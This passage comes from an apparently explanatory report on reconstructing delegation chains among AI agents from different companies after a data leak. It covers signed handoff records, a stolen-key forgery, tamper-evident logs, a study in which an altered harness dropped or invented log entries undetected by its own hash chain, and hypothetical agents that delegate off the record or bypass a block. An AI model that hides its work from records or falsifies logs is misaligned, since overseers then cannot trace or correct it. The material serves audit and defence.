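C's permission token does not show which files company 3 released or whether company 2 had brought C into the job. Liu and Yu propose a separate kind of signed evidence for each of these facts. An output record ties a company to the exact bytes its agent released, and ancestry evidence links C's work to B's and B's to A's. The companies need no shared authorization server, public log or workflow agreed in advance, so the method suits delegation structures that form while the job is running.

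### What an output record contains

When C finishes the translation, company 3's software hashes the files before it sends them to B, and signs a record containing the hash. C does not hold the signing key or fill in the fields. With invented values, the record might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System and instance | C, copy 52 | Identifies the agent and the running copy |
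| Operator | Company 3 | Shows whose public key to use |
| Creation and expiry | 14:09, 15:09 | Limits how long the record is valid |
| Parent reference | B's record | Names the agent that delegated the work |
| Ancestry depth | 3 | Gives the number of records from A to C |
| Chain proof | Hashes or signatures | Ties the record to its parent |
| Output hash | Hash of the translated files | Ties the record to exact bytes |
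| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | Exposes a second use of the same record |
| Binding scope | One turn | States which output the record covers |
| Lifecycle | New | Notes whether the copy is new, reloaded or otherwise derived |
| Policy and attributes | Empty | Holds optional details |

The record comes with an identifier computed from company 3's public key. The investigator's software looks up company 3 in a list of approved keys, confirms that the company's key has not been revoked, and checks the signature and the dates. It then hashes the files it received and compares the result with the hash in the record. If it keeps a list of the nonces it has already seen, it can also reject a record that has been presented before.

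The scope matters in the supplier case because the file may have become public through an upload to the storage tool T, which a record of C's reply to B would not cover. Company 3 could sign a record for each tool call, and the format has a label for this. But Liu and Yu's prototype has no tool-call identifiers or sequence numbers, so the investigator could not check that the records were in the right order or came from the right session.

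### Three ways to tie C's work to B's

In a signed linked list, C's record contains a hash of B's whole record, and company 3 signs the result. B's record contains a hash of A's in the same way. If somebody later changes B's record or removes it from the chain, the hash in C's record no longer matches.

The Merkle-chain variant represents the whole chain so far with a single hash, called the Merkle root. Software hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. In a long chain, this lets somebody prove that B took part without presenting every other record. Liu and Yu always check the full chain, so their comparison does not reflect this advantage.

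In the co-signed graph, companies 2 and 3 both sign a statement about the handoff. In simplified notation, *r*(B) and *r*(C) are the two agents' records, H is the hash function, and *r*′(C) is C's record before the companies have added their handoff signatures:

```
m = (protocol label, H(r(B)), r'(C))

Company 2 signs m.
Company 3 signs m.
```

The label stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. Since *m* includes the output hash and expiry time, company 2 approves only this piece of work, rather than all its dealings with company 3. Company 3 then signs the completed record. A handoff within one company, such as from A to A1, needs only that company's signature.

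### A stolen key

Suppose a thief copies company 3's private key and wants an upload of the confidential file to look like work that B delegated. The thief obtains B's record, computes its hash, writes a new record for C that names B as the parent, and signs it with the stolen key.

Under the linked list, the investigator's software finds a valid signature from company 3 and a correct hash of B's record, so it accepts the claim. The Merkle-chain variant fails in the same way, because the thief can compute the new root from the same records. Neither format includes a check that company 2 approved the handoff. The co-signed graph requires company 2's signature, which is missing, so the software rejects the claim.

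Liu and Yu prove this for any attacker who holds only the child's key. If the signature scheme and the hash function are secure, the attacker has a negligible chance of inventing a handoff from a parent that did not sign it. With either of the other designs, the attacker always succeeds. Their analysis also covers other thefts:

| Keys the attacker holds | Attempt | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
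|---|---|---|---|
| Company 3's | Name B as parent without company 2's approval | Accepts | Rejects |
| Company 2's | Change B's record after C has referred to it | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both companies' | Invent a handoff from B to C | Accepts | Accepts |
| One company's | Rewrite the end of a chain that lies wholly inside that company | Accepts | Accepts |

*HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing a chain of agents back to a person's authorisation, leaves stolen keys out of its analysis, according to Liu and Yu.

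The protection depends on what company 2 checks before it signs. If its software co-signs every request that carries a valid signature from company 3, the thief can ask for the missing signature. To prevent this, company 2 would have to compare each request with its own list of tasks, such as the mapping between b-71 and c-08.

Company 2 also has to be online, and if it refuses or does not answer in time, the companies cannot complete the record, though the work may still go ahead. In Liu and Yu's live test, the child agent asked for the second signature after its language model had already produced the text, so a refusal would have come too late to keep the confidential file from C.

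### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu tested their checking software on 27,000 invalid chains, which they had made by removing a record from the middle, moving a record to a different chain, or changing a parent after it had children. The software accepted none of them. This shows that it enforced its rules against a fixed list of attacks, but not that the list is complete.

On chains of depth five, checking the ancestry took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times exclude checks on the output record itself.

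In the live test, a parent agent read a child's Agent Card and sent it a task over A2A. The child called a tool over MCP, and a language model on the same computer wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each condition:

| Evidence | Tasks verified | Mean time per task | Size of evidence | False parent claim with the child's key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | Not applicable | 770.8 ms | None | Impossible to check |
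| Linked list | 30 of 30 | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepts |
| Co-signed graph | 30 of 30 | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejects |

The co-signed graph added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%, to the average task. The linked list was even slower, although it needs two fewer signatures per handoff. Differences of this size may therefore come partly from ordinary variation between runs, most likely in the language model, which took 681.3 milliseconds of the average co-signed task. The time spent issuing the evidence (11.6 milliseconds) and checking it (16.7 milliseconds) is a better guide to the overhead.

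A separate test on Amazon's AWS cloud ran the parent's signer, the child's signer and a coordinator on three machines in different data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Issuing the evidence took an average of 3.651 milliseconds and checking it took 5.015 milliseconds. The software rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key.

No independent companies took part in either test. The live test ran on one computer, so it did not measure delays on the public internet. The AWS figures leave out encrypted connections, a managed service for storing signing keys, and the time a language model needs. Companies 2 and 3 would have all three, and each would also need an employee or a program to decide what to co-sign. The cryptography itself looks fast enough for agents that spend most of a second on a single model call.

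### Whom the investigator has to trust

The scheme assumes that the runtime, the software that sends out and signs an agent's output, signs the same output it sends. If company 3 alters this software, it can sign one file and release another. The agent can be untrustworthy, but the scheme relies on the company that might later be blamed for the leak to record the agent's output faithfully.

Somebody also has to control who can add keys to the approved list. If any company can add itself, a valid signature from "company 3" proves only that somebody registered under that name. Such control is difficult when B finds C through a public registry and starts work seconds later, unless another organisation has already vetted company 3. Liu and Yu do not claim to protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves. They also did not build a production procedure for replacing keys or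 a way to tell every verifier that a key has been revoked.

Finally, signed records are reliable only if the two companies in a handoff don't collude. Companies 2 and 3 can sign for a handoff that never took place or agree not to sign for one that did.

### Logs that a company cannot quietly rewrite

Output records cover what passes between companies. The investigator still needs company 3's log to learn what C did in between, and company 3 could edit that log after the leak. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that exposes such edits.

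Each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If company 3 changes the entry for the public link, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Company 3 could get round this by recomputing every later hash, so the recorder also commits to the log outside the company. It groups entries into batches, for example of 100, and computes a Merkle root M(t) for batch t. It then combines this root with the result for the previous batch:

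```
R(t) = H(M(t), R(t-1))
```

The recorder publishes R(t), which is only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. An investigator who later receives a log entry and the hashes that connect it to R(t) can check that the entry was in the log when company 3 published R(t). Company 3 can encrypt the contents of the entries and release keys only for those in dispute, which would help protect the second customer.

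Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack. The table gives the share of attacks that each version of the log exposed:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
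| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Only the outside anchor revealed when a company kept two internally consistent logs. Without that anchor, company 3 in the supplier case could show company 2 a log that omitted the public link and company 4 a log that included it.

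The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took longer, about 30 milliseconds at the 99th percentile of all events. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These prices combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees.

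A company can also anchor its log with a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is an append-only public record that outsiders can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree on a trusted service beforehand, which would help companies whose agents have just started interacting. But they did not test the alternatives against it, and they accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies with an agreed auditor.

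Anchoring protects only what the company has already published. At C's rate of six events in five minutes, a batch of 100 would stay open for well over an hour. Unless company 3 also closed batches after a fixed time, it could rewrite the public link before committing to anything. The anchor also does not preserve the log. If company 3 deletes its files after 14 days, the investigator will have only 32 bytes proving that a log once existed.

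The recorder can link logs across companies, because an entry in one company's log can contain the hash of the event in another company's log that led to the work. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signed token from the delegating company. Without one, the company that did the work could point to an event that had nothing to do with the job.

### Work that leaves no record

Suppose again that C sends a difficult passage to E, an agent at a fifth company, and that neither company 3 nor E's operator issues a record. Every signature and hash the investigator checks can still be valid.

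The ancestry depth in C's record counts only from A down to C, so it exposes a missing ancestor but not anything C delegated further. Even if E's operator had issued a record, someone could leave it out and present a chain that correctly ended at C.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger signatures cannot solve this problem. The proof assumes that a company may leave actions out of its records but does not invent any. If company 3 recorded nothing about E, its records are the same whether or not C used E, so no method that relies only on those records can determine whether C worked alone. Adding signatures, hash chains or anchors does not help, because they cover only what company 3 recorded.

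The claim that C worked alone is much easier to disprove than to support. One reliable record of E's work on the passage would disprove it. To support it, the investigator needs evidence that would have revealed any other agent, such as a log from a gateway that C could not avoid. Zhao recommends comparing the company's log with such an independent record in both directions.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left a reply from the language model out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed as valid all 28 times. An independent ledger, which recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, exposed all 28 false logs.

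In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparing logs with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a test on other runs, three annotators read each log without the ledger, and their majority verdict caught 37% of the altered ones.

Logs can be incomplete even when no one acts in bad faith. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left refused tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

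### Evidence from other parties

Company 3 could run a ledger of this kind and block every other route out of C's network, as Dai and colleagues did. C's request to E would then appear in the ledger. This would catch faulty software and a compromised agent, but company 3 would still control the ledger and could hide E by having an employee or another system send the passage.

The company that hosts C's language model has records that company 3 cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. The provider might still have the request to E if C's model wrote it, but would have no record of it if ordinary program code had forwarded the passage.

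*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering the entries on every monitored channel, including tool calls, messages and delegations. If entry 17 follows entry 15, the investigator knows that entry 16 is missing. Before the system starts, its operator would also publish a signed list of the channels it monitors and those it knows it does not monitor. But an unlisted connection to E would leave no gap in the numbers. Sardianos and colleagues expect that, if the operator controls the recorder, only records from another organisation can expose the omission.

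A contract can give company 3 a reason to report E. Company 2 could forbid further outsourcing, or pay only after receiving a signed record of every agent that took part. In the Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, each participant signs the log of its own agents' actions. They note that the signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the actions happened. Similarly, a signed statement that C used no other agent would not prove that it was true. But if E's invoice turned up later, company 2 could show that company 3 had made a false statement rather than just kept poor records. Each company can enforce such terms only against the company it has a contract with, and the buyer has a contract only with company 1.

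Payments may leave evidence with a bank or payment company. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction and returns a receipt. If C paid E for one translation, the receipt could show E's operator and the time. A monthly subscription would identify the operator but not the job, and a free service would leave no payment record.

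The most direct outside evidence would come from E's operator, but the investigator does not know that E exists. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello that addresses this by having the service that receives a request publish a signed receipt. The service encrypts the receipt with a key in the agent's permission token so that only the agent's owner can read it. The owner then searches a public log for receipts linked to that token. If C had presented a token from the buyer's job to E, the buyer could find E's receipt without asking company 3.

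Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time needed to send it to a public log. Evasion and lack of adoption are bigger obstacles than speed. C could call E with company 3's own token, and the receipt would then go to whoever owned that token's key. E's operator could also collude with company 3 or not use the protocol. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero and acknowledged that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts.

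When an owner searches a log for receipts, the log's operator can return ten valid ones and withhold ten others without the owner noticing. Figuera suggests that owners download the whole log, or that services publish each receipt in several independent logs. A log's operator could also sign a statement that the search results are complete, which would at least make the operator accountable for omissions.

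A shared standard could make such records more common. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part of a job and link the records through the same identifiers. The records would normally be stored separately from the agent, because an agent that records itself cannot give a third party evidence that is hard to deny. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July, according to the document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September, but no IETF working group has adopted it.

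## Rebuilding a structure from surviving records

Signed handoff records exist mainly as prototypes and drafts, so an investigator today has to work with whatever ordinary files and logs survive. The investigator first preserves these files and logs, then collects them, links each agent to whoever gave it work, arranges the events in a timeline and marks what is missing.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out how much of a delegation structure can be rebuilt from the records on a single machine. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. People run it on their own computer or a rented server and instruct it through messaging apps such as Telegram.

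### Preserving and collecting the files

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, such as sending a message or starting a sub-agent. After each action they saved a copy of the disk and compared it with the previous copy to see which files had changed. They also read the program's source code to find out what the files meant.

Suppose company 1 in the supplier case ran A and A1 on OpenClaw. Its machine would hold these records:

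| Record | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned | Stays on disk after the job |
| Session index | The list of sessions, and often which agent started each one | An entry can disappear when a sub-agent finishes |
| Sub-agent registry | Each sub-agent's task, start and end | Disappears at once or, by default, after 60 minutes |
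| Runtime log | The start and end of each tool call | 24 hours |
| Configuration backups | Earlier settings, including models and permissions | A few past versions remain |

The buyer's confidential file appeared online a few days after the job. By then the registry entry for A1 would normally be gone, but the transcripts of A and A1 should still exist.

The runtime log needs the most care. OpenClaw deletes old logs when it starts up or when somebody changes the log settings. If a machine has run without a break, logs older than 24 hours may still exist until an investigator restarts the program. Copying the disk before restarting preserves them.

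When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the transcript, adding "deleted" and the time to the file's name. An investigator can still read the conversation and see when the session was deleted, unless somebody has erased the file itself.

### Linking a sub-agent to its parent

When A starts A1, A's transcript records a call to a tool named `sessions_spawn`. The call contains the instructions that A wrote for A1 and the identifier of A1's session, which is also the name of A1's transcript file. The session index may record the same link in a field named `spawnedBy`. With shortened, invented identifiers, the three files fit together like this:

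```
A's transcript     sessions_spawn, "Draft the report", child session 7f3a
Session index      subagent:51c2, session 7f3a, spawnedBy main
A1's transcript    7f3a.jsonl
```

If OpenClaw removes A1 from the index when the job ends, A1's transcript often remains on disk, and an investigator can still find it through the spawn call in A's transcript. The `parentId` field on every transcript line links that line to an earlier one in the same file, and does not identify the agent that started the session.

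A1's transcript labels its instructions "user", as though a person had typed them. An investigator who opened only that file might conclude that the buyer had told A1 what to write, but the spawn call in A's transcript shows that the instructions came from A. Messages from Telegram also start with a header giving the sender's name, account number and time. A missing header suggests that a message didn't come from a person, though not every channel adds one.

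OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs, which start without any message. It keeps their history in separate files, so an investigator can identify actions that did not immediately follow a user request.

Few systems keep records this complete. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. That study recovered no delegation records, partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging and partly because the researchers had not looked for structured records of actions. Even on OpenClaw, the records only link agents on the same machine. If B ran on another machine, A's transcript would contain its request to B and B's reply, but not how B did the work.

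### Building a timeline and marking the gaps

Gruber and Hilgert published a tool that merges transcripts, logs and configuration changes into one timeline. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match a request to save a file with the reply and see whether the save failed. The runtime log uses the same identifier, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that somebody edited the transcript.

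The timeline should also mark what the records cannot show. OpenClaw does not store the complete text that the model received at each step. In long sessions, it replaces earlier material with a summary and marks where it did so. Many model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit what drove the decision. The investigator might be able to prove that A sent B the whole folder but not find out why.

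Rerunning the job will not reliably answer that question, because the same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert repeatedly asked OpenClaw to set a reminder under fixed conditions, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks instead.

The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. It does not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the files last in ordinary use. The exact file names may soon be out of date, but the method of following spawn calls from transcript to transcript should remain useful for longer.

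### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what records must provide before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They name five dimensions, each of which can fail while the others hold:

| Dimension | The auditor's question | A failure in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | T's log shows an upload but not which file |
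| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | B's log omits a failed attempt with another translator |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether an action broke a rule? | No entry shows whether the buyer approved sharing the file |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Nothing connects C's upload to B's request |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Company 3 could edit its log without detection |

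An auditor who checks a rule can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the last result is unavoidable when the rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry contains. For example, if the buyer required approval before sharing and nobody logged approvals, no number of other entries would show whether the agent complied. Later analysis cannot recover a detail that left no trace anywhere, and a signature that company 3 adds after the leak does not rule out earlier edits by that company.

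For attribution they define two measures. Both start from a responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried out an action back to the principal. For action *i*, let *d(i)* be the length of the true chain. Let *r(i)* be the length of the part that the records support, counting from the one who acted and stopping at the first break. With *n* relevant actions:

```
Attribution completeness  = (number of actions with r(i) = d(i)) / n
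Attribution chain depth   = (r(1) + r(2) + ... + r(n)) / n
```

Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover. Attribution chain depth is the average length recovered.

### The supplier report without company 3's log

Suppose company 3 has deleted its log, while companies 1, 2 and 4 have kept theirs. Take six actions from the buyer's job, and count only people and agents in the chains, because T is a tool:

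| Action | True chain | Length | Length recovered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A sends files to B | A, buyer | 2 | 2 |
| A1 drafts the report | A1, A, buyer | 3 | 3 |
| B downloads supplier documents | B, A, buyer | 3 | 3 |
| B sends documents to C | B, A, buyer | 3 | 3 |
| C saves files in T | C, B, A, buyer | 4 | 1 |
| C creates the public link | C, B, A, buyer | 4 | 1 |

The last two actions appear under C's name in company 4's log. Company 2's log shows that B gave C work, but C has other customers, and only company 3 recorded which request led to which upload, so these actions can't be traced past C. Four of the six chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 4/6, or 67%. Attribution chain depth is 13/6, or about 2.2; it would have been 19/6, or about 3.2, if every log had survived.

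The reconstruction scores 67%, but both lost chains lead to T, where the leak happened. The measures give every action equal weight, so a reconstruction can score well without explaining the one action under investigation.

Small changes in the evidence affect the result. If all of company 3's agents shared one account at T, company 4 could not name C. Depth would fall to 11/6, or about 1.8, but completeness would stay at 67%. If instead the public file's hash matched a file that B had sent to C only for the buyer's job, an auditor might accept the match as the missing connection for the public link. Completeness would then rise to 5/6, or about 83%, and depth to 16/6, or about 2.7. The match would not be conclusive, since C could have mixed the buyer's file into another job.

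An investigator usually cannot calculate either measure, because both require the true list of actions and the true length of each chain. An unrecorded handoff, such as one from C to a fifth company, would be missing from the calculation. The measures are better suited to tests in which researchers set up the job themselves and then remove some of the logs.

### A security scan and a timing test

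Nian and colleagues support their case with results from their own tools. One scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

The scan shows that insecure code is common in these projects, and an attacker who exploits it could also corrupt the records. It does not measure whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents did, because it examined code, not logs from real jobs. The six projects were also chosen, so they are not a representative sample. The raw count may overstate the problem, since only 134 findings fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings for OpenClaw and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

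The other test measured Aegis, software that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes a signed record before letting them through. Across 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

As with the delegation gateway, the delay is too small to justify not keeping records. But the test covered single tool calls, not handoffs between companies. Aegis recorded which agent made a call and in which session, but not the whole chain behind it. On C's machine, it could have logged the public link in detail without identifying the buyer. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

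### Joining the logs of several companies

Even if each agent keeps good logs, those logs may not combine into a good record of the whole process. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage system in which separate agents check the applicant's credit, the income and the property's value, and a fourth makes the decision. Each agent logs to its own database and meets its own compliance requirements, yet nobody can reconstruct the decision as a whole. The missing information can include exceptions that someone granted and the reasons for them.

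The investigator cannot count on companies to use a common log format either. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes the logs of three organisations consistent, easy to cross-reference or even compatible in format. Company 2 might record "task completed" when C returns its files, while company 3 records "completed" only after C has cleared its working folder.

A common record format would help connect the companies' logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for requests between agents, with fields for the calling agent, the receiving agent, the parent step, the outcome and an identifier for the whole job. If all four companies recorded the same job identifier, one search would find the buyer's job. But someone must create that identifier and every company must pass it on, which many companies have reasons not to do. Surapani and colleagues note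 that putting the logs on a shared ledger makes records hard to alter but does not establish which ones belong together, so the problem would remain.

An investigator can sometimes correct for clocks that disagree. Suppose company 2's log shows B sending documents at 14:05, and company 3's log shows C receiving them at 14:02. The documents cannot arrive before B sends them, so company 2's clock must be at least three minutes ahead of company 3's. If company 3 records C sending a reply at 14:09 and company 2 records it arriving at 14:13, company 2's clock can be at most four minutes ahead.

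The investigator can now convert times, assuming both clocks ran steadily. C created the public link at 14:07 by company 3's clock, which was between 14:10 and 14:11 by company 2's. If company 2 cancelled C's permission at 14:10:30 by its own clock, the investigator cannot tell from the clocks which came first. A log entry that names the preceding event would settle the order without relying on clocks.

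Retention periods differ too, so an investigator should ask each company to preserve its records as soon as its name comes up, and negotiate access afterwards. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms take a long time to appear, so logs may need to be kept long after the agent is no longer in use.

Somebody also has to keep the separate trails connected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That works when one company or marketplace coordinates everything. In the supplier case, company 1 coordinates A, A1 and B, while company 2 coordinates B and C, so no single company has the job for the whole chain. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning operational accountability to particular roles before work starts, so that accountability does not depend on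 finding one decisive actor afterwards.

### When two records contradict each other

Suppose company 3's log contains the entry "14:07, public link, blocked", while company 4's contains "14:07, public link, created", and both entries have valid signatures. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) analyses a conflict of this kind, in which a customer's software reports that it blocked an action but the provider's records show that the action took effect.

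The working web address shows that a public link existed, which supports company 4 on that point. It does not show who asked for the link or whether company 3 lied. Several explanations could fit:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| C tried twice, and the second request bypassed the block | Different request identifiers in the two logs |
| Company 3's software recorded a block but let the request through | The same request identifier in both logs, and a network record of the request leaving |
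| Somebody else used company 3's account at T | A login from a machine that C did not use |
| One company changed or invented its entry | An earlier copy of the log outside that company's control |

Much of this evidence will exist only if the companies arranged for it beforehand. Li and Xia list what organisations should settle before an agent acts across their boundary. Applied to companies 3 and 4, the agreement would cover:

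- Which identifiers both companies must record for each request, and what words such as "blocked" mean. "Blocked" could mean that the request never left company 3 or that T refused it.
- Whose signatures each company accepts, which version of the rules applies, and when a cancelled permission stops being valid.
- Which records each must keep and disclose, and what happens if a record or service is unavailable.
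- Who coordinates the response to an incident, and who decides a dispute that the records cannot settle.

Under the proposal, neither company can overwrite the other's statement. If company 3 discovers a mistake, it adds a correction that identifies the original entry, and both stay on file. Whoever checks the evidence can rely on a statement, reject it, mark it uncertain or refer it to the agreed decision-maker. If no evidence settles a conflict, it stays open.

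Li and Xia offer a conceptual design without a prototype or measured costs. Like signed handoff records, the design fails if the companies collude. It also must be set up in advance, so companies whose agents find each other during a job would need to have accepted the same standard terms beforehand, perhaps by joining a shared marketplace.

### What the combined record exposes

Even successful reconstruction creates privacy and security risks. A copy of OpenClaw's folder contains whole conversations, files about the user's projects and preferences, and the keys that the agent uses to reach other services. Anyone who stole the investigator's copy could read the owner's messages and use the connected accounts until someone replaced the keys. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person.

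Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how much personal data an organisation may collect and keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with these limits, but they do not offer a worked-out method for reconciling the two.

Trade secrets are at stake too. The buyer's investigator most needs company 2's mapping from b-71 to c-08, but that mapping also reveals company 2's translator. Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that investigation logs must connect events across agents and time to be useful, while privacy requires keeping those events unconnected. They found no framework that achieves both.

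Whoever holds the combined record gains power over everyone in it. Someone with all four companies' logs would know what the buyer plans to purchase and how company 2 organises its work. Li and Xia warn that a detailed store of evidence can become a surveillance system, and that a failure at one shared service can stop work at unrelated companies. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about surveillance by cloud companies. A few of these companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

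### Limiting what others can see

Logging metadata without content is one way to reduce the cost. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has no field for messages or files. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each organisation keep its own signed log, with a hash in place of the details an agent sends to a tool. Such logs could show that agent A called agent B, B called agent C, and C used tool T. An investigator who had the exact contents of a suspected request could use the hash to confirm it.

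They could not show that A had turned the buyer's prohibition into a preference, because that requires the text of both instructions. But a few well-chosen fields, such as a label for confidential files and a reference to any approval, would let an auditor check the buyer's sharing rule without reading the files.

Hashing also doesn't always hide a request's content. If a request contains only the name of one of 200 known suppliers, anyone with the log can hash all 200 names and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each request before hashing it prevents this, but the company must then store those values for a later investigation. Even without any content, metadata listing calls from B to C is enough to expose company 2's supplier.

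With selective disclosure, a company keeps fuller records but shows each recipient only part of them. Li and Xia propose attaching a note that states who may see the extract, for what purpose, and which fields the company left out. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a recipient might get only totals, records without names, or, after showing a compelling need, identifiable records. Company 2 could show the buyer's investigator everything under b-71 and withhold the second customer's job.

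That would leave open whether the file had leaked through the second customer's job. Company 2 could search those records itself and report that the file was not there, but the investigator would have to trust the company's search. A neutral reviewer could inspect both jobs and tell the buyer only what is relevant to the leak. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. They also mention requiring an outside adjudicator's approval before anyone sees identifiable records.

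If the neutral party permanently stored everyone's logs, the risk of theft would grow, and governments might demand access. Surapani and colleagues call for clearer rules on encryption, access and retention before organisations use shared logs in this way. Ideally, several companies could reach a joint verdict without anyone holding the whole record, but Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

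For ordinary work, it is probably better for each company to keep its own metadata and, for a limited time, encrypted content. A neutral reviewer would get access only after an incident. This avoids a permanent central store and protects the second customer better than opening all the logs to the buyer. But the investigation would then depend on what each company has kept. If company 3 has already deleted its log, the reviewer will face the same gap as the buyer's investigator.

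## Inferring a structure from outputs alone

If companies 1, 2 and 3 have all deleted their logs, the investigator may have little more than the report the buyer received. Its text can still hold evidence of who wrote it. Agents can mark their text as they write, if their operators agree beforehand. Researchers have also inferred the links between agents from a system's outputs without its operators' help.

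### Marking text as an agent writes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. A watermark is a slight, secret change to these scores. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent its own watermark, a method called Implicit Execution Tracing.

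Each agent has a key. While B writes, company 2's software shuffles the vocabulary using the key and the preceding token, adds a small pattern of bonuses and penalties also derived from the key, and then undoes the shuffle. This makes B slightly more likely to choose some tokens, and the favoured tokens change with the preceding token.

An auditor who has the keys can later check the text. Let x(j, a) be the bonus or penalty that agent *a*'s key gives to token *j*. One token proves very little, so the auditor's software averages these values over a sliding window of *w* tokens. If B wrote the passage, B's average should be above zero, while the other agents' averages should be close to zero. Near a change of author, the leading agent's margin over the runner-up shrinks, and a cumulative sum helps to locate the change:

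```
f(t, a) = (x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + ... + x(t+w-1, a)) / w
z(t)    = highest f(t, a) - second-highest f(t, a)
C(t)    = sum of (z(i) - average z) from the segment's start to t
```

The software places a boundary where C(t) is furthest from zero, if that distance exceeds a threshold, and then searches for more boundaries. It labels each segment with the name of the agent that dominates it.

Here is an example with invented scores for six successive windows and a threshold of 0.25:

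| Window | A1 | B | C | Margin z | Cumulative sum C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

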